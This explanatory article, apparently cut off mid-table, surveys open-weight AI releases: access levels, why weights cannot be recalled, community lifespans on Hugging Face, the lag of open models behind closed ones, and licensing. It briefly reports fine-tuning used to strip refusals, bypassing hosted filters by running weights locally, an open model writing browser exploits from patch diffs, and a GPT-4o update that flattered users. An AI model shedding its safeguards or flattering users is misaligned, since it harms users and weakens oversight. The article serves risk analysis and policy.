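# Open-weight AI models: degrees of openness, and whether release should depend on risk and capability

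## What a model release contains and why weights differ from the rest

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Examples include Meta's Llama family, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", a software term meaning roughly that anyone may read, change and share a program's code. The term fits poorly because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code used to produce them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer "open-weight" for most public releases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also holds that a term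 from software does not fully capture what is specific to AI.

### From data to download

Suppose a company wants to build a language model called Heron. Staff and contractors first collect text from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out material they do not want the model to learn. The remaining text is the training data, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

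Engineers also write the training code, the programs that pass this data through a neural network, and choose the settings for the run. Heron's network has billions of weights, each of them the strength of one connection between two nodes. They start out as random numbers. The code takes a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the real one, expresses the error as a number L, and shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers L:

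w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. Pre-training repeats this step across the whole dataset. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

In a second round, called post-training, the company keeps adjusting the same weights using far less material: sample answers, human ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions. At this stage Heron learns to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, and the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights.

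Weights can't run without deployment code (also called inference code), which loads them onto a chip, splits a user's message into tokens and turns the output back into text. If the company offers Heron as a chatbot, it will add more software, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, account checks, and logs that staff search for abuse. These service-level safeguards run on the company's servers and are not part of the weights.

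The documentation includes a technical report, which describes the training, and a model card, which lists test results and known weaknesses. The licence sets the legal terms for who may use which part of the release and for what.

On release day the company uploads Heron's weights, a little deployment code, a model card and a licence to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It keeps the dataset, training code and filters private. This makes Heron a typical open-weight model. Meta's Llama models are a real example. Meta publishes inference code for them but no training code, under a licence with restrictive conditions.

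*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), an early attempt to sort these parts, groups them by what an outsider could do with them. The first group gives access to the model itself, and covers the weights and any way of querying or adapting it. The second helps outsiders analyse risk, and includes information about the training data and evaluation results. The third helps them replicate the model, and includes training code and configuration settings. The groups overlap, since nobody can rebuild Heron exactly without its original data, even with all its training code. Later taxonomies mostly sort the parts by type instead, into code, data, weights and documentation.

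### What sets weights apart

Training data and training code are used to produce a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of a training run that somebody else paid for. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting 60.8 GiB file fits on a USB stick, and the model runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. A person with only the data and the training code would have to pay for those 2.1 million hours again. For the most capable models, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of development from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

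Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish models with public weights: more people have access, users can customise the model more, they can run and adapt it locally, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor use. The paper attributes both the benefits and the risks to these properties. A hospital can run Heron on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A researcher can inspect the network's internals, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is hard with hosted models because companies regularly retire them.

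Customisation mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. The user starts from the finished values of w instead of random ones, so a small dataset and modest computing power can be enough. A language community can fine-tune Heron to improve its grasp of their language, and somebody else can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards with adversarial prompts, and where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can use it to weaken refusals. But the company runs the service, so it can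 inspect the fine-tuning jobs and close accounts.

Service-level safeguards run on the developer's servers, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere avoids them without needing an attack. If the developer publishes a filter alongside the weights, the user can leave it off. OpenAI acknowledges this in the gpt-oss model card, which says that businesses may need to add safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. Whether use can be monitored depends on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish use on a person's own computer, on a rented general-purpose cloud, and on a platform that specialises in serving models. Specialised platforms know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some oversight with them, but a private machine has no such intermediary.

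A developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

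Developers have tried to withdraw models after releasing them. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already copied it and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The following year Microsoft (2025) released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system, on 25 August and removed its code on 5 September, after finding that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. By then at least one outside developer had reposted both the code and the model. Takedowns deter casual users who will not hunt for a copy, but they do little to stop determined users.

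Unlike downloaded weights, hosted models can be withdrawn, which is not always to their users' advantage. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everybody, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026). By 1 July it had restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Such an order could not have switched off a model stored on users' own disks. That counts against open weights for people worried about misuse, but in their favour for businesses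 that depend on a model.

Weights differ from code and datasets because they are a complete capability, ready to run. Code and datasets are no easier to recall once released; the VibeVoice code spread too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, but it does not settle any particular case, because researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime.

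### Levels of access

Downloadable weights are one option among several. Solaiman's 2023 paper is the origin of the now common idea that releases lie along a gradient. It set out six levels, based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists.
2. Gradual or staged. The developer widens access over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms in between.
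3. Hosted. Users type into an interface on the developer's servers and can do little else.
4. Cloud or API access. Users send requests from their own programs through an application programming interface (API), and sometimes fine-tune the model there.
5. Downloadable. Users get the model, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open. Every component is public.

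Further down the list, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, and the developer has less control over its risks. Solaiman treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating works badly for downloads because approved users can pass the files on. Leaks can also undermine a plan to release in stages. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

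The second level, staging, differs from the others because it is a schedule for moving between levels. Solaiman noted that GPT-2 itself would count as downloadable today. A later policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues divided Solaiman's "downloadable" and "API access" categories into finer ones, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. Bengio and colleagues adapted Bommasani's work into a table with seven levels, the first four of which people usually call closed.

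| Solaiman, 2023 | Example | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Imagen (Google) | Fully closed | Flamingo (Google) |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | (no equivalent) | |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Hosted | Midjourney v7 |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | API access to the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| | | API access to fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B (Meta) | Weights available for download | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
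| Fully open | BLOOM (BigScience) | Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| | | Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | |

BLOOM, a multilingual model from a volunteer research community, appears in both halves of the table. It is an example of full openness in the 2023 paper but falls one step short in the 2026 paper, although the model itself did not change. The newer scale includes licence terms, and BLOOM's licence restricts some uses.

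A single scale still leaves out a lot about a release. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but the 2026 scale would put it in the same row as Llama 4, which has more restrictive terms. The scale would have no row for a group that published an excellent dataset but no weights.

### Available and accessible

Both scales describe what a developer makes available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that this is separate from access, which is whether people can use what is available. They break access down along three axes.

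Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 GB, so loading the model takes 11 chips. Those chips cost nearly $300,000 at early 2025 prices, not counting servers and electricity. Storing the weights at lower precision cut the minimum to eight chips and about $200,000. Nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-4's weights, but the model was more accessible to a small university department because it cost $10 per million input tokens and nothing up front.

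Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, software tools and the skill a user needs. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025), a talk on the same work, the speaker asked how many people in the audience had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one, and counted far fewer of the latter. Utility, the third axis, is whether the model suits a person's purpose once it runs, which depends on the languages it handles, the length of text it accepts and how recent its training data is. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1, and Amharic was not one of them, so the model is little help to an Amharic speaker even though it is free to download.

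All three axes apply to harmful users as well as to everyone else. A model that is too expensive for most academics is also too expensive for most criminals, and an easy interface helps both groups. In the talk, Solaiman gave the example of the man who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT, a closed system with a very easy interface. The list of published files is therefore a poor guide to who will benefit from a model or be harmed by it.

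High running costs provide only limited reassurance about open weights. They stop attackers with little money but not well-funded ones, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-funded attackers. Running costs can also fall after release without any decision by the developer, who cannot undo the release. Other companies were soon selling access to Llama 3.1 405B for $5 per million input tokens, and compression methods let large models run on less hardware.

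### Two questions about openness

Debates about open models often conflate a descriptive question with a normative one. The descriptive question is which parts of a release are public, on what terms, and who can put them to use. Much of the answer can come from reading the licence and opening the files. The normative question is what should decide how much a developer releases. The answer depends on how people weigh the benefits against possible harm and how they measure that harm. One measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow.

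The confusion is easy to fall into because people use "open" both to describe a release and to praise it. Two engineers could agree about every file in Heron's folder and still disagree about whether the company should have uploaded it. Tse and colleagues separate the description from the judgment. They set out the benefits of openness at length, then state that these do not by themselves determine whether a given model's weights should be public.

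Whether release should depend on risk and capability has become a more pressing question as open models have improved. In August 2026 the UK government's AI institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). To answer the question, we first need to know which parts a release contains, because its benefits depend on them. An outsider with only the weights can test Heron for bias, but would need the training data to find out whether the bias came from there.

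## How long open models stay in use: the Hugging Face study and the Kimi models

Users can lose interest in a model's weights even though the developer cannot take them back. How long a release matters can be measured by how long people discuss the model, how long it keeps up with newer models, or how long anyone keeps running it. These periods can differ greatly, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

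### A million models on Hugging Face

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) measures discussion on Hugging Face to study whether lasting communities form around open models, as they do around open-source software, and how those communities govern themselves. Its dataset covers every model on the site from 25 May 2022 to 10 December 2024, a total of 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors, with all comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files). Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had any comments or pull requests.

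Most of the models that were discussed at all received very little discussion. On average, 1.96 people took part and activity lasted 43.49 days, a figure that includes activity by bots and by the occasional person who joined months later.

The Hugging Face study took the models with at least 100 days of activity, aligned them by the date of the first message, and averaged the comments and contributors in each week. Both averages peaked early, fell steeply for about 50 days and then stayed low. The 100-day minimum excludes every short-lived model, so the curve shows that even longer-lived models lost most of their activity within two months.

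The authors also asked whether big communities last longer. For each model with at least ten contributors they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares every week with every later week:

τ = (pairs in which activity rose − pairs in which it fell) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that activity rose throughout, and −1 that it fell throughout. Communities with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3. If no two weeks tie, activity was lower in the later week in more than 65% of pairs of weeks. The larger communities declined more, although popular software projects usually outlast obscure ones. Some of this difference comes from the measure. A model usually needs a very busy launch to collect 100 contributors, so its activity has further to fall. A model with ten contributors spread over a year has many empty weeks, and ties between them can pull τ towards zero.

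Interest in open models as a whole grew fast over the same period. The last three months of the data contain 769% more comments than the first three, and 1,410% more new models. Users moved from one model to the next, a pattern the authors call nomadic. They show it with models tagged for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software for its own chips, because the shared hardware makes this group of users easy to follow. Comments peak when a model comes out, many from people struggling to run it on their own machines. They drop off within weeks and peak again on the page of the next release. Models tagged for finance, art and role-playing show the same pattern. In one role-playing community, much of the activity followed the releases of a single user who posts compressed, easy-to-run chatbots.

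### Why models are unlike software projects

Choksi and colleagues attribute the difference to what outsiders can contribute. People can read a program's code, so a stranger can find a fault, change a few lines and send the change to the maintainers. Everyone can see who wrote what and argue about it. The work accumulates in one place, and switching to a rival program takes effort, so users and developers tend to stay.

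Outsiders can't easily improve a model's weights. Nobody can read through billions of numbers and correct a few by hand, and retraining costs money. Developers with spare computing power generally use it to train a new model instead. Most pull requests from outsiders therefore improve the documentation.

Software communities sometimes leave a project together. Many OpenOffice users and developers moved to LibreOffice, which began as a fork, or independent copy, of the same code. The possibility of a fork gives contributors some power over whoever runs a project. The Hugging Face study compares the platform to a software world with a hostile fork every 50 days. When people leave that often anyway, threatening to leave gives them little power.

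The Hugging Face study infers that short-lived communities hinder governance. Groups that break up after a few weeks have no time to appoint maintainers, agree on norms or hold anyone to account. Instead, communities of users form, who ask for access, documentation and technical help but have little say in what the developer does.

They also argue that if a model will soon be out of date, permission to use it is worth less than knowledge of how its developer built it, because that knowledge carries over to later models. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that they do not consider either kind of openness more desirable in general.

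### Process openness and use openness

The two kinds of openness make up the paper's Dual Openness Framework. Process openness means that people have everything they need to reproduce a model bit for bit, including the training data, the weights, the random seeds and detailed documentation of the training. Use openness means that there are no restrictions on what people may do with the model. Ordinary open-source software has both, because anyone who can read the code can work out roughly how the program does its job. But releasing a model's weights, even under a generous licence, does not show people how the model was trained.

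The Hugging Face study applies the framework to the models with the most persistent discussion. It ranks models by adding up the number of different contributors each week, so ten people who come back every week for ten weeks count for more than 50 people who each appear once. It uses four of the models as case studies.

Meta's Llama 3 8B is closed in both its training data and its terms of use. Meta withholds the data. Users must give personal details and wait for approval, companies with more than 700 million monthly users may not use the model commercially, and nobody may train other models on its output. Much of the discussion on the model's page concerns these rules. One thread about rejected access requests drew 53 replies, and in other threads users pointed each other to copies uploaded elsewhere.

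OrangeMix, an anime image generator that one person made based on Stable Diffusion, counts as process open but use restricted. Its page gives detailed technical specifications, but users could not tell from conflicting information online whether commercial use was allowed.

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v2 is use open but process closed. It has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenAI has not published the training data or code. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments, mostly to answer technical questions.

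Geneformer, which predicts patterns in gene activity, is the only model in the group that is open in both respects. Its maintainer, who represents a consortium of researchers, answered requests for code and data, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes, which rarely happens with other models. One case cannot show that openness led to this collaboration, because a tool for professional biologists also attracts people with the skills to improve it.

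The study's summary of its results does not match its table. The study refers to the "top ten models", but the table has eleven rows, and the summary accounts for only nine.

| Category | Authors' summary | Rows in their table | Models in those rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process open, use restricted | 5 | 4 | BLOOM, Stable Diffusion v1-4, OrangeMix, ChatGLM-6B |
| Use open, process closed | 1 | 1 | Whisper-large-v2 |
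| Open in both respects | 1 | 1 | Geneformer |
| Closed in both respects | 2 | 5 | Llama 3 8B, QR Code Monster, Mistral 7B, XTTS-v2, Miqu |
| Total | 9 | 11 | |

The figure of five may come from counting Geneformer, since a total of five of the eleven models have an open process. The table is the better guide because it names every model. According to the summary, the typical long-discussed model has an open process and a restrictive licence, but the largest group in the table has neither an open process nor an open licence. People will evidently keep discussing a model even when both are closed.

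Some of the ratings are also generous. One Geneformer user complained that the page lacked some of the code and data needed to repeat the published examples, and another asked for the original dataset because only a tokenised version was available. OrangeMix's maker warned that many of its ingredients derive from a leaked model. In the table, "process open" is therefore closer to "well documented" than to "reproducible bit for bit". The distinction is still useful because people often confuse the complaint that they can't find out how a developer made a model with the complaint that they aren't allowed to do what they want with it.

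### Discussion and use

The 43-day average is biased downward because the data end on 10 December 2024. A model released on 10 November could show at most 30 days of activity, however long people went on discussing it. Late models make up a large share of the total, because new models were appearing about 15 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. If the rate grew by a steady percentage each month, about three in ten of the models came out in the last 100 days. The authors describe no correction for this. They could have restricted the average to models with a full year of data, or used survival analysis, which estimates durations when some cases are still running at the end of a study.

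The decay curve is more trustworthy than the average. Its 100-day minimum excludes the newest models, and the steep fall comes in the first weeks, for which every model on the curve has data. The finding that attention fades quickly therefore still holds, but the exact figure of 43.49 days deserves little weight.

People may keep using a model after they stop discussing it. Many comments come from people who can't get a model to run, so silence may mean that it works. A company that runs a model on its own servers has no reason to post about it. The Hugging Face study also notes that some communities talk elsewhere. Volunteers at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, mostly use the chat service Discord and treat Hugging Face as a place to store weights.

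Choksi and colleagues based their analysis of activity on comments and pull requests. They also collected download counts, which would come closer to measuring use, but a single snapshot of downloads would not have shown the models' lifespans. Hugging Face's counts cover the last 30 days, so anyone who wants a history has to save the figures every month.

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked directly for use of open models by reading scientific papers. They chose eight families of open language models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3 in 2024, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. They found 258 cases in which the research needed a model's weights. These came from 242 papers, since some used more than one family.

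For comparison, Miller and colleagues examined 137 papers that used closed models, in which researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Access to the weights would have allowed seven other kinds of work, five of which were impossible without it: continuing a model's pre-training, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it, and testing hardware with it. The other two, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, were sometimes possible through a company's API, within the limits the company set.

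GPT-2 accounts for 49 of the 258 cases, although its last version came out in November 2019 and OpenAI had far stronger models by the end of the sampling period in 2024. This suggests that GPT-2 stayed in use for years but does not prove it, because the total does not show how many of the 49 papers were published late in the period, and choosing papers by citations favours older ones. The other seven families date from 2023 and 2024, too recently for the sample to show whether they will stay in use as long.

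There are good reasons to expect some open models to stay in use. Researchers can still repeat old experiments on them, which Miller and colleagues note is impossible with closed models that a company has retired. Businesses have a financial reason to use them. According to the newsletter Interconnects, costs fall dramatically once a permissively licensed open model can do a given task, while the best closed models come to be used for harder and more valuable work. A firm that has tested an open model on sorting invoices gains little by replacing it just because a newer one is better at physics.

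Continued use of this kind weakens the case for valuing process openness above use openness. A laboratory that works with the same weights for five years needs permission to use them for that long. Knowing how a model was trained helps people who build the next one, but most users will not build one.

### How quickly Kimi models replace each other

It is easier to tell how long a model stays competitive than how long people use it, because independent testers publish scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates three Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI: K2 Thinking to 6 November 2025, K2.5 to 27 January 2026 and K2.6 to 20 April 2026. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose from 145.6 to 148.2 and then 151.6, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The next flagship, K3, came out in July, so each of the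 three earlier models was the leading Kimi model for about three months.

From 16 July, Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform, according to the technology blog Interconnected. It released the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models and agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

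*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October after cutting hacking material from the model's training data. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, 100 days after those of K3. The model was closed for the twelve days in between, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page of independent test results, listed it as proprietary.

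The Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, and that the extra training covered coding, 3D design, financial research and long-running agent tasks. The release is an exception to the view of Choksi and colleagues that developers have little incentive to update existing weights, but it fits their account in that Moonshot did the updating rather than the community.

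Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that by October K3.1 Pro had passed two rivals from Chinese companies, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, on an index run by Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index with a score of 337. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open models with 323. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

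### The lag behind closed models

Raschka turns such scores into a lag in days. Suppose an open model has a score S. On any date t,

lag = t − T(S)

where T(S) is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. An open model's score does not change after release, so its lag grows by one day every day. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and by the same arithmetic K3 was 224 days behind. The lag of the best open model therefore rises steadily and drops each time somebody publishes a better one.

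This partly explains why estimates disagree. The lag is shortest on release day, so an average over several months comes out higher. Epoch AI, which uses averages, put the lag at three months in October 2025, with a gap of around 7 points on its index. By May 2026 the average since January was four months and 8 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than before.

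The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers can tune a model to public tests or train on the questions by accident. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an essay from 2026, puts the lag at six to eighteen months. It argues that the lag is more likely to grow than shrink because closed models are improving most at long, specialised tasks in fields such as law and healthcare, where the training material is not on the public web and public benchmarks capture little of the progress.

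| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Average on the same index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Interconnects, 2026 | The essay's overall assessment | 6 to 18 months |
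| Raschka, K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 | Progress Index, day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days |

Three to four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on general indexes in late 2026, but on a particular task the lag may be much longer or almost nothing. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Every figure in the table compares only public releases. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

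### Licences, and whether releases pay

The licence terms of the Kimi models have changed along with the models' abilities. Moonshot published K2 in July 2025 under the very permissive MIT software licence, but added a requirement that companies display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, keeps a rule of this kind and adds a stricter one for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold applies to revenue from all sources, so a cloud company that earns $30 million a year, almost all of it from storing files, would need an agreement to rent out K3. An accounting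 company with the same revenue could build K3 into its program without one, because the rule does not cover products in which the model only powers particular features. Purely internal use is exempt, as is access through Moonshot's certified partners.

Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison gave Moonshot credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". On the day of the release, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

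Under the Dual Openness Framework, K3 is less use open than K2, although anyone can download both. K3 came with new terms, but K2 remains under its old licence. A hosting company that dislikes the new terms therefore has another reason to keep using an older Kimi model after it has fallen behind newer ones.

Moonshot has an obvious motive for the change, since it pays for the training and any host can then sell the model without having to recover that cost. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay on the economics of open models, argues that no company's open releases currently pay for themselves. It attributes these releases to a combination of heavy investment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic over everyone else, the prestige of openness, and light regulation. The essay predicts that a Chinese laboratory that overtook Claude and GPT would keep its weights private, and cites Meta, which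 promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped releasing them when it appeared to be ahead. Epoch AI's data are consistent with this, since they list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API.

The usual reply is that openness earns money indirectly. Outside developers write free software that makes a model more useful, and a single good release can win more users than a marketing campaign. *Open Weight Durability* accepts that the free software was valuable a few years ago, but finds the argument weaker now that most models are interchangeable and the same tools work with all of them, including closed ones. It suggests better prospects for companies that profit from something else, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company that sells further training of models.

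Interconnects also considers Nvidia the one company with an obviously good reason to publish weights. But it reports strong demand for Moonshot's and Z.AI's coding subscriptions, even though their models are free to download, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than run a model themselves. This is plausible for K3, whose weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 20 H100 chips. The K3 licence protects this income by making large competing hosts negotiate, a restriction that may be needed to keep the releases going. Nobody has yet shown that the income covers the cost of training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

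These arguments concern future releases. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people could keep running the copies of K3.1 Pro they had already downloaded. The best open model's lag would grow by a day each day until another developer published a better one, and existing models would probably stay in use longer.

### Whether a short life lowers the risk

A model that is out of date in three months may do less harm after that, though the harm does not necessarily end. People who want to misuse AI have reasons to prefer better models, just as everyone else does. Once stronger models are widely available, an old one adds little to what a malicious person could do anyway. Defenders also gain time to find and fix the weaknesses that a model of that strength can exploit.

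Even if newer models make K3 out of date by December, it can still do everything it could do in July. If K3 is capable enough for a harmful task, a criminal who has it on a disk does not need K3.1 Pro, just as the firm sorting invoices does not need the newest model. Old models may even become easier to misuse as hardware gets cheaper and people share versions without refusals. Training safeguards into a later version does not add them to the earlier one.

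Defences can catch up with an old model only if people fix the weaknesses it can exploit. When a browser's makers repair a flaw, the corrected code may become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare it with the old code to work out how to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which Z.AI's open model GLM 5.3 used this method to produce working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Updates close these flaws, but the next set of repairs gives the same model new code to compare. Advice on making a dangerous virus would be worse still, because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to it.

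The lag between closed and open models helps defenders more than the short life of each open model does. If open models trail by three or four months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will take about that long to appear in one that anyone can download and keep. During that time, the closed model's developer can watch how people use the ability, and others can prepare for its spread. Replacing open models more often does not lengthen the lag and may shorten it. A developer who is unsure whether a model is safe to release should therefore take little reassurance from the likelihood that attention will soon move to another one.

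## Dividing openness into code, data, weights and documentation

Anyone can download Heron and build on it, but a novelist can't check whether it learned from her books, because nobody outside the company can search its training data. Four labels describe such a release more precisely than "open" does. A release is code-open if the programs for building, testing or running the model are public, data-open if the training data are public, weight-open if anyone can download the weights, and documentation-open if the reports and test results that describe the model are public. A release can have any combination of the four.

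### What each part allows by itself

If the company had published only Heron's code, engineers could have seen how it filters text and adjusts the weights, looked for mistakes, and reused the programs on their own data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in the law review article *Untangling AI Openness* that inference code reveals a model's structure, and so what it could do in theory, while training code helps others repeat the developer's work. Neither kind of code shows what Heron has learned, because the same programs produce a different model from different data. The benefits therefore go mostly to people who build models. The risks are small, except for code that detects abuse. The messaging app Signal, for example, keeps its spam filter private because spammers would read the code and adapt.

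With only the data, outsiders could look for pirated books or medical records, or count how many pages are in Amharic. They could also train their own model. Nobel and colleagues describe how an investigator at the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. A private dataset could contain the same material without outsiders knowing. But the data would not show how Heron answers a question, and few people could afford to train a copy.

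Publishing data can also do further harm, for instance by spreading private photographs more widely. It gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, which a large company can survive more easily than a volunteer project. Some datasets are only partly open. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, is free only for non-commercial use, while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is free for anyone to download. Even when a dataset is public, important choices can stay hidden if its makers filtered it with a private model.

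With only the weights, people could run, fine-tune and study Heron, but not rebuild it or trace a bias back to the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains why people disagree about how much the weights matter. People who care about transparency will miss the code and data, which outsiders need to reproduce a model, while those who worry about misuse will look first at the weights, which people need to repurpose it.

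A buyer or regulator with only the documentation could learn what Heron is for and where it performs badly, but would have to take the company's word for it. Most documentation is safe to publish, though detailed records of a system's errors can help attackers find its weaknesses. Some of the most useful records are rarely published. Nobel and colleagues examined ten leading models, some open and some closed, and found no public logs or performance records from ongoing use for any of them.

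The parts are poor substitutes for one another. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. Experts could check whether the training data included enough examples of people like her in the dark, and they could use the weights to test how the model responds to such scenes. Only the car's logs could show whether the system detected her that night or misclassified her as a shadow.

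### How the main frameworks score a release

The four labels are too coarse for a detailed comparison, since "code" could mean a whole training pipeline or a short script that loads a file. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components, of which two, sample outputs and model metadata, are optional. It arranges the 15 required components in three cumulative classes. The table sorts these 15 under the four labels.

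| Class | Code | Data | Weights | Documentation |
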